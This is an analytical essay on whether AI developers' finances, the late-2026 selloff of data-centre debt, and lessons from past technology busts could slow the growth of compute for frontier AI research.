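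Without the share sales, the money would have run out after 2.2 years, so the largest listing in history extended expansion at that pace by only about eight months.

To keep expanding without new investors, Anthropic needs its revenue to grow as fast as its compute bill, by 77% a year or about 15% a quarter. In the third quarter, revenue after costs other than compute was $12.4 billion and compute cost $9.9 billion, so the company would keep a surplus if both grew at the same rate. If revenue grew more slowly, the company would eventually use up the surplus and then its cash. The table applies each growth rate in full from the first year.

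| Revenue growth per quarter | Growth over a year | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 47%, as in the third quarter | 4.6-fold | no new investors needed |
| 23%, half as fast | 2.3-fold | no new investors needed |
| 15% | 1.8-fold | no new investors needed, but with little to spare |
| 12%, a quarter as fast | 1.6-fold | about 4.5 years |
| 6%, an eighth as fast | 1.3-fold | about 3.3 years |
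| none | none | about 2.9 years |

So Anthropic's revenue can still cover its computing commitments if growth halves once, but not if it halves twice. By one measure, growth has already halved. Sacra estimates that the company's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, or 23% in three months. The broker GF Securities estimates $81 billion for the end of October and about $89 billion for December. If the December figure is for the end of the month, growth is about 15% a quarter, almost exactly the break-even rate. These are analysts' estimates, not company figures, and a single strong month could change them.

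The calculation also assumes that other costs stay at 27% of revenue. If they do, Anthropic has to earn at least $1.37 of revenue for every dollar it spends on compute to avoid using up its cash. It earned $2.08 in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third, and another drop of the same size would bring the figure to $1.36, just below the minimum. The figure depends on prices and efficiency as much as on the number of customers.

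These results put Anthropic in a fairly strong position to reach the earlier forecast dates. Even with no revenue growth, it could keep expanding past the end of 2028, when Clark thinks an AI system will probably be able to build its own successor. It might not last until 2030, the late end of the AI Futures Project's range for automation. It also has not clearly reached the financial threshold of paying for further growth from revenue. It met that test in the second quarter, but its margin was much smaller by December.

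### Will customers keep spending more?

Optimists can point out that Anthropic has grown much faster than forecast. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the company had told investors its run rate could reach $70 billion by 2028. Sacra estimates that it passed that figure about two years early. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in the twelve months to September. A company without enough compute to meet demand may also have lost some growth that new data centres could restore.

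Models are also getting cheaper to run. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 cost customers about 40% less per task than its predecessor, through lower prices and better efficiency, and that the company had maintained its profit margins. Customers' total spending can still rise if demand grows by more than prices fall.

Anthropic could also fall far short of its investors' hopes for revenue and still pay its bills. To cover the average bill of $116 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, it needs revenue of about $159 billion a year, a little over twice its third-quarter pace. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that Anthropic's valuation at the time, $965 billion, implied revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. However, even the growth needed to reach that range, roughly 50 to 60% a year, is less than the 77% Anthropic needs to keep expanding at the same pace without new money.

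The pessimistic case is that revenue depends on customers who can leave before the computing bills peak. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many businesses use models from several companies and switch when a better or cheaper one comes out. According to Sacra, OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI publish models that anyone can download and run. The coding company Cursor built one of its models on a Moonshot model. Anthropic can also drive customers away by competing with them. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product.

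Customers may also decide that they are spending too much on AI overall. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which the consultancy Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they had invested. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* identifies the slower third quarter as a possible sign that demand for Claude Code and other products is nearing its limit. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, thinks Anthropic may make a profit for a quarter or two and then return to losses.

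Cape Fear Advisors calculate Anthropic's revenue over the four quarters after September under two scenarios. If revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, it will total $193.6 billion, leaving about $70 billion after the committed compute bill and other costs. If growth keeps slowing as quickly as it did between the second and third quarters, revenue will total $81.7 billion, about $10 billion too little to cover those expenses. Anthropic has enough cash to cover that shortfall many times over. It would be in danger a year or two later if revenue had levelled off at about $84 billion a year and the compute bill had risen to $116 billion.

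Anthropic expects its growth to slow and is relying on its research to stay ahead. Mowshowitz summarises its business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Even if it succeeds, it will have to raise more money from investors unless customers will pay for the results.

### OpenAI needs investors sooner

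OpenAI's finances are much harder to assess. Altman said the company would end 2025 with annualised revenue of $20 billion. In August 2026, press reports put the figure above $40 billion. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that it was close to $70 billion, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. A jump that large in about seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two reports may not measure the same thing. Both figures are also hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' estimate in October that all the leading AI companies together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion, since Anthropic accounts for most of that.

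The best available figures for OpenAI's spending are a year old. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, from December 2025, gives cloud commitments of $1.4 trillion and a forecast operating loss of $74 billion in 2028, about three quarters of that year's expected revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $100 billion. If the $70 billion report is right, OpenAI is well ahead of this plan, though its costs may have risen too.

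OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Reuters. If OpenAI burned $280 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030, somewhat less than if it repeated the forecast 2028 loss every year, it would average about $66 billion a year. At that rate, $30 billion would last five and a half months, and the proceeds of a share sale as large as Anthropic's would last about 21 months.

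OpenAI has indicated that it may list its shares in 2027. The Korea Times describes this as the next test of investors' appetite for AI, and Anthropic's share price will influence how much they are willing to pay for OpenAI's shares. On these assumptions, even after a record listing, OpenAI would have to raise money from investors at least twice more by 2030. If they refused, it would have to slow down unless its revenue had grown much faster than it planned.

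## The autumn 2026 selloff of AI data-centre debt

Many of the companies that rent compute to Anthropic and OpenAI borrow heavily to build their data centres. In October 2026, investors began selling the debt of the riskier companies and demanding much higher interest on new loans. This threatens the supply of compute even for a developer with plenty of cash.

### Who borrows, and what repays the loans

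By the start of December 2026, companies had borrowed more than $500 billion for AI that year, according to a Reuters analysis carried by CNA. A loan's risk depends mainly on where the money to repay it will come from.

*Hyperscalers* are very large cloud-computing companies, such as Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. They raised $279 billion of the total, more than 2.5 times what they raised from bonds in all of 2025. They repay this debt from the whole company's earnings, so if one of Amazon's data centres stood empty, Amazon would still repay its bondholders with money from its other businesses.

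*Neoclouds* are younger companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, one of the most indebted, owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September. It repays its lenders from contracts with a few customers, including Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Many of its loans are *secured*, meaning the lenders have a claim on particular chips and on the payments from particular contracts. As KSL's *Private credit roundup* explains, such contracts make lenders depend less on the resale value of the chips and more on a few customers continuing to pay. CoreWeave has also sold *unsecured* bonds, whose holders have no such claim and would probably lose the most if it failed.

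A *special-purpose vehicle* is a company set up to own a single project. It borrows to build a data centre and repays the loan from the tenant's rent. Its lenders depend on the building opening on time as well as on the tenant paying.

### How much more lenders want

A *spread* is the extra yield a borrower pays over a safe benchmark, such as a government bond. Investors measure it in *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a government bond yields 5% and a company's bond yields 7%, the spread is 200 basis points. When investors sell a bond, its price falls and its yield rises, because the next buyer pays less for the same interest payments.

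The Reuters analysis covered 110 bonds that mature between 2029 and 2033. The table shows how much their spreads rose in the three months to early December.

| Borrower | Rise in spread, in basis points (median where there are several bonds) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
| Major cloud companies as a group | 18 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data centre to Amazon | 61 |
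| Data-centre projects as a group | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| Galaxy, for a campus it leases to CoreWeave | 290 |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | 557 |

Black Pearl and Galaxy each lease data centres to a single tenant, but Galaxy's spread rose almost five times as much. The most likely reason is that lenders trust Black Pearl's tenant, Amazon, to pay its rent and are less sure about Galaxy's tenant, CoreWeave. Oracle is large and long-established, but its debt is far bigger than the cash it generates.

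CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 17.5% by December. The company had sold them in the spring and early summer at yields of 9.6 to 9.8%, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026).

Some of the increase in borrowing costs has little to do with AI. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) notes that yields on long-term US government bonds reached their highest level since 2002 and that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time since 2023. These changes affect every borrower, including Amazon, and they come on top of the spreads in the table.

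AI shares fell as well. The worst day was 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, when investors worried that the result would slow data-centre construction. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that an index of chip shares fell as much as 11.2% that day. By late November, the US chip index was 40% below its peak for the year and South Korea's main share index was down 48.5%, while the broader S&P 500 had lost only 8%. Those figures come from a note by the broker JM Financial, summarised in NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026). Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had meanwhile doubled its quarterly revenue to $115.8 billion.

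### What the price of default insurance implies

A *credit default swap* insures a lender against a borrower's default. A lender insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's bonds at a price of 1,100 basis points would pay the seller 11% of that amount, or $1.1 million, each year. If CoreWeave defaulted and bondholders recovered 40 cents on the dollar, the seller would pay the lender the missing $6 million.

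To break even, the seller has to charge about as much per year as it expects to pay out:

yearly price ≈ default rate × share of the loan that lenders lose

At a price of 11% and a loss of 60%, the default rate is 0.11 ÷ 0.6, or about 18% a year. Compounded continuously, that gives CoreWeave a chance of e^(−5 × 0.183), or 40%, of getting through five years without a default, and a 60% chance of defaulting in that time.

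Dealers quoted CoreWeave's credit default swaps at 1,038 to 1,194.5 basis points in mid-October, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026). The table applies the formula to CoreWeave, using these quotes, and to two other borrowers. It assumes that lenders would recover 40% of what they are owed if a borrower defaulted.

| Borrower | Price of five-year insurance, in basis points | Implied chance of default within five years |
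|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 288 | 21% |
| SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor | 424 | 30% |
| CoreWeave | 1,038 to 1,194.5 | 58 to 63% |

These percentages depend heavily on the recovery rate. At a price of 1,100 basis points, the implied chance of default is 50% if lenders recover 20% of their money and 75% if they recover 60%.

They also probably overstate what investors expect. Sellers charge more than their expected losses because they want to be paid for taking on the risk, and a rush of lenders buying insurance can push the price up further. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a CoreWeave bankruptcy by 2029 at 28% in late November, Protos reported. A default rate of 18% a year would put the chance of default at about 32% by the start of 2029 and 43% by the end, though a company can default on a bond without going bankrupt. Polymarket's traders gave both Anthropic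 and OpenAI a 9% chance of bankruptcy by 2027.

### From dearer debt to less compute

A fall in the price of CoreWeave's existing bonds makes new borrowing more expensive but doesn't change what the company pays on those bonds, because their interest is fixed. Borrowing $10 billion costs $0.7 billion a year in interest at 7% and $1.75 billion at 17.5%. The difference of $1.05 billion is more than the roughly $0.83 billion a year that CoreWeave would earn from its operations at its third-quarter pace of $207 million a quarter.

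A difference like that can determine whether a new data centre gets built. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion to build one, must repay the loan in equal instalments over five years, and expects $2.8 billion a year in rent after running costs. At 7% interest, it would owe $2.44 billion a year and make a profit. At 17.5%, it would owe $3.16 billion a year and make a loss. The developer would have to find a tenant willing to pay at least $0.36 billion more a year, or not build the data centre. AI developers that rent compute would therefore either pay more for it or get less.

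CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, ruled out selling more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). The company planned a new secured loan instead, at an expected interest rate of 7 to 7.5%. CNA reports that the loan would cover more than 90% of the capital expenditure on the data centres it was meant to fund. If CoreWeave borrowed 90% of a project's cost at 7.25% and the rest at 17.5%, it would pay about 8.3% on average. As long as secured lenders keep lending, the jump in CoreWeave's bond yields raises the cost of financing a new data centre by much less than the yields themselves have risen.

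The remaining tenth still needs funding. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that CoreWeave expects customers' advance payments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its spending in 2027. The company expected about $9 billion in advance payments and deposits within three months.

So far CoreWeave hasn't cut its spending plans. In its third-quarter results it raised the lower end of its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $35 billion to $37 billion, because it expected to deliver some equipment early (CoreWeave, 2026). Customers had signed contracts worth $132.5 billion in future revenue, almost three times CoreWeave's debt. But they pay only for what it delivers, and much of the money will go on running the data centres. In the first nine months of 2026 CoreWeave's operations brought in $5.6 billion in cash and its capital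 expenditure was $23.6 billion, so it had to find $18 billion elsewhere. Interest cost it $846 million in the third quarter, four times its operating income.

If lenders stopped funding new projects, AI developers would feel most of the effect later, because large data centres take a long time to build. A loan refused in late 2026 would mostly reduce the compute available in 2028, the year of Clark's forecast.

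Data centres that are already running would probably stay in use even if their owners went bankrupt, because the creditors would want the rent and a stronger company might buy the sites cheaply. Many neocloud failures could therefore limit the growth of compute without taking much existing compute away from AI companies.

### What has been delayed, and who is insulated

So far, the selloff has most clearly disrupted companies' plans to raise money. In mid-October, The Business Times' *Market sell-off, rising rates test AI data centre deal boom* (2026) reported that three data-centre and energy businesses had pulled or paused share listings within a week. One was Firmus, an Australian data-centre company backed by Nvidia, which had hoped to raise $5 billion. It had about $30 billion of debt and couldn't convince investors that its revenue would grow as fast as it forecast.

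In November, the data-centre operator QTS cut a planned debt sale from $800 million to $300 million rather than pay much higher yields. But as The Business Times' *Blackstone's QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half* explains, QTS had wanted the money to replace a bank loan. It could keep that loan, so no data centre depended on the sale.

Local opposition and late power connections seem to have stopped or delayed more construction than lenders have. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) relays a count of projects that developers cancelled after local opposition. About half of them by value were cancelled in the three months to September, before the selloff began. Edged Compute's data centre in Chicago won't open until 2028 because of delays in power transmission, and the rating agency S&P downgraded its bonds because of the delay.

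A delayed project can also lose its tenant. Some contracts let the customer cancel if the data centre isn't ready on time, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026). The lender would be left with a half-finished building and no rent to repay the loan. This gives lenders good reason to charge more for projects that are far from completion, which makes those projects harder to finish.

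One earlier cancellation did involve financing. In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped plans to expand their data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, from about 1.2 to 2 GW. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* attributes the cancellation to difficult financing terms and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its compute needs. Meta was reportedly interested in the extra capacity, so the compute may have moved to a richer company rather than disappeared.

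Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are the best-protected borrowers, and projects that lease to them share some of that protection. But their capital expenditure is growing faster than their cash, and at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta it exceeded operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can still borrow cheaply, but they now have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding at this rate.

Oracle is much more exposed and matters a great deal to OpenAI, for which it has agreed to develop 4.5 GW of data-centre capacity. UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps* reports a warning that a downgrade from Oracle's BBB rating could force investors restricted to investment-grade debt to sell its bonds, even if they expected to be repaid.

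### When the supplier guarantees its customer

Chip companies have also been helping their customers borrow. In *supplier financing*, the seller invests in the buyer, lends it money or promises to pay if the buyer can't. The buyer gets cheaper loans and can order more of the seller's products.

Nvidia does this on a large scale. It holds stakes worth $47.9 billion in private companies and has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases, by JM Financial's count. It has also agreed to buy, through April 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. Broadcom has made a similar commitment to Anthropic, covering the leases on the chips and equipment that Broadcom supplies.

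These guarantees help as long as most customers can pay. If OpenAI couldn't pay its rent, Nvidia would have to cover some of it, and would probably also sell fewer chips to the companies that build data centres for OpenAI. Nvidia could probably afford this, since the rent falls due over several years and the whole guarantee is smaller than Nvidia's revenue in one recent quarter. But a downturn that hurt OpenAI would probably hurt Nvidia's other customers too. Lenders appear to have considered this kind of risk with Broadcom, which had the highest median spread of the five major chipmakers in the Reuters analysis, at 123 basis points.

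Investors got a brief test of how much the industry depends on Nvidia when its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November. He resigned after reports of two affairs, one of them with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing has denied that she was a spy. Nvidia's shares fell more than 12% in early trading, while those of its rivals AMD and Broadcom rose, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). A fund manager told the newspaper that Nvidia's technical plans were safe for several years, but that Huang had personally coordinated a very complicated supply chain. Under Huang, Nvidia had also invested much of its cash in cloud companies and AI developers, and a successor might have been less willing to do so.

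Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, after pressure from President Trump. The Irish Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as chief executive* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% that day. CoreWeave and Nebius, another neocloud, gained more than 25%, compared with about 4% for AMD and Broadcom, according to Business Today's *'I am honoured to return to NVIDIA'*. This suggests that investors see neoclouds as unusually dependent on Nvidia's support, although neocloud shares swing more than most and had already fallen a long way. Bond investors were less reassured, and CoreWeave's unsecured bonds still yielded about 17.5% nine days later. On 4 December, Nvidia's own shares fell by more than 7%, as investors again questioned whether AI revenue would cover the cost of the infrastructure.

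### A bursting bubble, or choosier investors

Some economists and former officials think the selloff may be the start of a crash. Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told CNN that markets had lent AI companies too much money too quickly. Mediafax reports that he expects the bubble to burst before the November 2028 presidential election and to do damage closer to that of the 2001 dot-com crash than that of the 2008 financial crisis.

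The economist Paul Krugman is less sure that AI is a bubble, but more worried about what would happen if it is. He argues that a burst AI bubble would almost certainly cause a recession, probably worse than the one after the dot-com boom, and that unemployment would stay high for several years. He doubts that the companies spending the most on AI will capture enough of its benefits to earn their money back. The research firm Gartner expects data-centre operators to need about $8.5 trillion to cover their costs through 2030, but expects AI revenue over the same period to total only about $3.6 trillion. If that happens, it thinks more than 80% of neoclouds would stop operating as independent companies.

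Others think investors are getting better at telling good borrowers from bad ones. A strategist at JPMorgan, quoted in The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026), says markets have moved on from "blind enthusiasm" and begun to distinguish between companies and between the ways they raise money. JM Financial points out that profits have stayed strong, and blames the fall in shares on higher interest rates, political resistance to data centres and doubts about the quality of the financing.

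The bond prices mostly support this second view. Spreads rose by 15 basis points for the four richest companies and 557 for CoreWeave, whereas a general panic would probably have raised them sharply for nearly everyone. Demand for compute also looks strong. CoreWeave says rental prices for its older chips rose by 30 to 50% in one quarter, which would be odd if the industry had built too much. The company has an interest in reporting strong demand, but its revenue also grew by 168% over the year.

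However, a low spread on Alphabet's bonds shows only that lenders expect Alphabet to repay them, which it could do just as easily if it stopped building data centres. Shareholders care more about whether the spending will pay off, and they have become much more pessimistic. If they persuaded the hyperscalers to spend less, neoclouds and chipmakers would lose orders even if the hyperscalers could still borrow.

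The two views imply different things for 2027, roughly as follows.

| | If a bubble is bursting | If investors are becoming selective |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the four largest US cloud companies | Falls below the $730 billion or so expected for 2026 | Rises to about $935 billion, as JM Financial's note projects |
| Loans secured on customer contracts | Dry up, or cost far more than 7.5% | Remain available to companies with reliable customers |
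| Neoclouds | Fail in large numbers, including some with good contracts | The weakest sell their sites to stronger companies |
| Chip rental prices | Fall as customers cut back | Stay high |
| US economy | Goes into recession | Slows somewhat at most |

The difference matters most for OpenAI. Anthropic has a large cash reserve from its share sale, and its main suppliers include Google and Amazon. OpenAI depends more on Oracle and on CoreWeave, to which it has committed about $22 billion, and it still needs investors' money. JM Financial described OpenAI's latest funding round, in November, as smaller and cheaper than before, and called it the first sign that outside investors were pulling back from weaker customers. If investors become more selective, OpenAI could have to slow its AI research while some other companies continue at nearly full speed.

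Spending growth would slow even in the milder outcome. Spending would rise 28% to $935 billion, compared with a 77% rise in 2026, and would be about $350 billion lower than if the 2026 trend continued. The cloud companies are due to announce their first spending plans for 2027 in late January.

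## What happened when earlier technology booms lost their money

If the cloud companies cut their spending in 2027, AI will lose its investors in the middle of a boom, as earlier technologies have. British railways lost theirs in the late 1840s, and American telecom and internet companies lost theirs after 2000. AI research has also lost much of its funding twice. Railways and the internet kept growing after their crashes, while AI research took much longer to recover.

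### British railways in the 1840s

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway. A few lines paid shareholders 10% a year, while government debt paid about 3%. Over the next three years Parliament approved 8,000 more miles, nearly all to be funded by private investors. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) calls this boom, by many measures, the greatest technology mania in history. Share prices peaked in July 1845 and had fallen 64% by October 1849.

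| Year | Miles approved | Investment | Miles open | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8 million | 2,044 | £4.5 million |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1 million | 2,441 | £6.1 million |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0 million | 3,036 | £7.5 million |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9 million | 3,945 | £8.4 million |
| 1848 | 371 | £33.1 million | 5,345 | £9.8 million |
| 1850 | 8 | £13.1 million | 6,621 | £12.7 million |
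| 1860 | | £10.9 million | 10,433 | £26.4 million |

Railway spending peaked two years after share prices did, at 7.3% of British output. The four largest AI spenders would come close to that share of US output in 2028 if their spending kept growing as fast as in 2026. Railway shareholders paid for their shares in instalments, so many still owed money long after prices began falling. Companies also preferred to finish half-built lines, since a little income was better than none. Anthropic's long contracts for compute could have a similar effect, because the payments fall due whether or not investors are still enthusiastic.

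The boom ended because the railways earned too little. Investors' plans implied revenue of about £60 million a year by 1850 or 1852, but in 1852 the railways took in £15 million. Construction cost about 50% more than planned. In 1849 companies cut their dividends sharply, and the misleading accounts of George Hudson, the best-known railway promoter, came to light.

Britain's railway network nearly tripled between 1845 and 1850, mostly while share prices were falling. Companies then added about 380 miles a year during the 1850s, far fewer than the 1,400 they opened in 1848 but more than the roughly 100 a year they had opened just before the boom. Revenue per mile did not return to its 1845 level until 1856. In a separate paper, Odlyzko finds that railway investment in the boom of the 1860s matched the scale of the 1840s. Investors had hoped for 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and Britain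 eventually had about 24,000, in the early 1920s.

An earlier railway boom ended better. Share prices collapsed in the panic of 1836–37, but investment rose from £3.3 million in 1836 to £11 million in 1839, and investors who held on earned more than the market average. At the time, nobody could have told from share prices alone whether the losses would last. This outcome also helped mislead investors in the 1840s, who expected their own losses to be just as temporary.

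### American telecoms and the internet, 1996 to 2002

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the industry to new competitors, and companies raced to lay fibre-optic cable between cities. Odlyzko puts the cost of these long-distance networks at around $100 billion. The companies had badly overestimated demand. Executives repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than 12-fold a year, but it was doubling only about once a year. Engineers were also finding ways to send much more data through each fibre, which added to the excess capacity.

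The Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, peaked in March 2000, had lost 78% by October 2002, and took 15 years to regain its peak. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002.

Internet traffic kept growing throughout the crash, and so did some of the research that later made the internet profitable. Odlyzko gives the example of web search. Yahoo considered search so unimportant that it paid other companies to provide it, and few people expected online advertising to earn much. Several start-ups and university groups worked on search anyway, and one of the start-ups, Google, went public in 2004. But while a small group could afford to work on search in 2001, very few organisations have the money to train a frontier AI model.

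### The AI winters

AI researchers call the two periods when their field lost its funding *AI winters*. The first began in Britain in 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill concluded in a report for the country's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what it promised. Its methods worked on toy problems but failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities a program had to search grew too quickly. The government then ended its support at all but a few universities. In 1983, after Japan announced a similar project, the government returned to the field with the Alvey programme, a £350 million joint effort with industry in advanced computing.

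Research continued in other countries during those ten years. At Stanford University, a program called MYCIN used several hundred rules to identify blood infections and recommend antibiotics. It was an early *expert system*, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. Expert systems became the basis of a commercial boom in the 1980s.

Many expert systems ran on specialised computers called Lisp machines. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same programs for less money, and the Lisp machine market, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed. Customers also found that expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on unusual cases. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had begun a computing programme in 1983 that it expected to cost about $1 billion over ten years. In 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office cut AI funding deeply. Investors did not return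 on a large scale until after 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

Progress slowed in those 25 years, but researchers did much of the groundwork for today's AI. They published the standard method for training neural networks in 1986, just before the field lost its funding. In 1989 a team at Bell Labs used it to read handwritten digits. The field mostly lacked data and computing power, and the computing power came from people who had no interest in AI. Researchers trained the 2012 network on two graphics cards designed for video games.

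In the earlier AI winters, computers kept getting cheaper every year even though AI funding had fallen. AI companies could not count on that now. They buy about half of TSMC's most advanced chip production, so a collapse in AI spending would leave chipmakers with much less money for improving their chips.

The busts also had different causes. Railways and fibre worked as promised but earned too little to repay the people who built them. In 1973 and 1987, the technology itself had disappointed AI's backers. The 2026 selloff is closer to the railway and fibre busts, since AI companies' revenue is growing severalfold a year and investors mainly doubt that it will cover the cost.

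### A study of 51 innovations

Famous crashes may not be typical of new technologies. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) studied 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. It looked for bubbles, defined as a rapid rise in share prices followed by a fall, in the shares of the companies that brought each innovation to market. It used statistical tests because earlier work had mostly relied on hindsight (INFORMS, *A study of 175 years of stock market activity*, 2018). It found bubbles in 73% of cases, which *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* gives as 37 of the 51.

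The bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical, better known to the public, and made other products more useful. AI fits all three descriptions. Companies also raised more money from shareholders during larger bubbles. Investors who held the shares from the start of a bubble to its end still did better than the market, but those who bought at the peak could have lost heavily.

So a crash would be weak evidence that AI is a failed technology. But because the study covers only innovations that turned out to be important, it can't show what share of bubbles form around useful technologies. It also measures share prices rather than research.

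The economist Randall Morck suggests that bubbles may be useful to an economy. Companies usually spend too little on innovation because much of the benefit goes to others. A bubble can make up for this by drawing large sums into a new technology, even though many investors lose their money. By this reasoning, investors could pay for most of the work needed to reach the AI threshold without ever profiting from it.

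### How long AI chips last

Railways and fibre remained useful for decades, so their owners could afford to wait for customers. AI chips have much shorter lives, though estimates vary. Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, estimates one to three years, because the chips run constantly and get very hot. According to Mint's *Nvidia wants AI chips to become fungible asset*, some lenders assume a chip keeps its value for three to four years, large cloud companies use five to six years in their accounts, and Nvidia says its best chips can earn money for up to ten.

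AI chips seem to last fairly well. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that large cloud companies have kept older Nvidia models in service until seven to nine years after their launch. One university computing centre replaced about 0.4% of its A100 chips and 0.8% of its newer H100s a year. The H100 figure is based on just 146 days of data, though, and a company may work its chips harder than a university does.

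Investors mostly argue about how companies account for *depreciation*, which spreads the cost of a machine over its expected life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but only $5,000 a year over eight, so assuming a longer life makes profits look higher. Meta extended the life it assumes for most of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025, which added $2.59 billion to that year's profit, according to *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026). The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old chips productive, but Rajgopal points out that a working chip can still have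 been a bad investment.

The dispute also affects how much compute companies can afford. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 7% to buy chips and repays the loan in equal yearly payments. If the lender expects the chips to keep their value for six years and allows that long for repayment, the company pays $2.1 billion a year. If the lender allows only three years, the company pays $3.8 billion a year. Nvidia announced a $500 billion plan in August 2026 to help AI developers borrow against its chips, but Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* found that lenders wanted stronger guarantees than Nvidia had first offered.

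For most of 2026, chip prices supported the optimists. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that an H100, a chip launched in 2022, was worth more than it had been a year earlier. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* cited figures showing newer B200 chips reselling for 58% more than their original price.

Rents then fell in November. An executive quoted in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* said that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40% in a few weeks. The hourly rent for a B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, then recovered slightly. Falling rents are one sign that a bubble is bursting rather than that investors are becoming choosier, but a few weeks of prices aren't enough to tell which is happening in a market where most contracts are private. The prices do show that a chip's value depends on the boom as well as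 on its age, because old chips are valuable when new ones are scarce and would lose that advantage in a crash.

The table shows how much computing power would be left if companies stopped buying chips altogether, assuming that they had bought 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before and that every chip stops working at the same age. The growth rate is in line with Epoch AI's estimate of recent growth.

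| Years without new chips | Compute left if chips last 3 years | If they last 6 years | If they last 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | 64% | 98% | 100% |
| 3 | none | 94% | 100% |
| 5 | none | 60% | 97% |
| 6 | none | none | 94% |

Most of AI companies' computing power is in recently bought chips, so little of it disappears at first. If chips last six years, the companies would still have nearly all of it after a crash as long as the dot-com one, but none after a ten-year gap like the one in Britain. In the 1850s, British railway companies could add to the lines they already had, whereas AI companies would have to start again. The same computing power would cost about a fourteenth as much after ten years if chips had kept improving by 30% a year at the same price, but somebody would have had to pay for those improvements.

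### Delay, consolidation or cheap compute

A crash could delay AI research by cutting its compute. Suppose nobody bought new AI chips for two years. That would be a much deeper cut than the one in railway investment, which stayed above a fifth of its peak throughout the 1850s. Effective compute has been growing about 12-fold a year, according to estimates in 80,000 Hours' article. If chips lasted six years and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow about 9-fold over the two years, equal to roughly ten months of growth at the old rate. If chips lasted three years and algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, it would grow by less than half, equal to about two months of growth at the old rate. Research would then be between 14 and 22 months behind.

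That delay is long enough to matter for a forecast like Clark's, but much shorter than an AI winter. It would be longer if investors stayed away after the two years, as they did after 1987.

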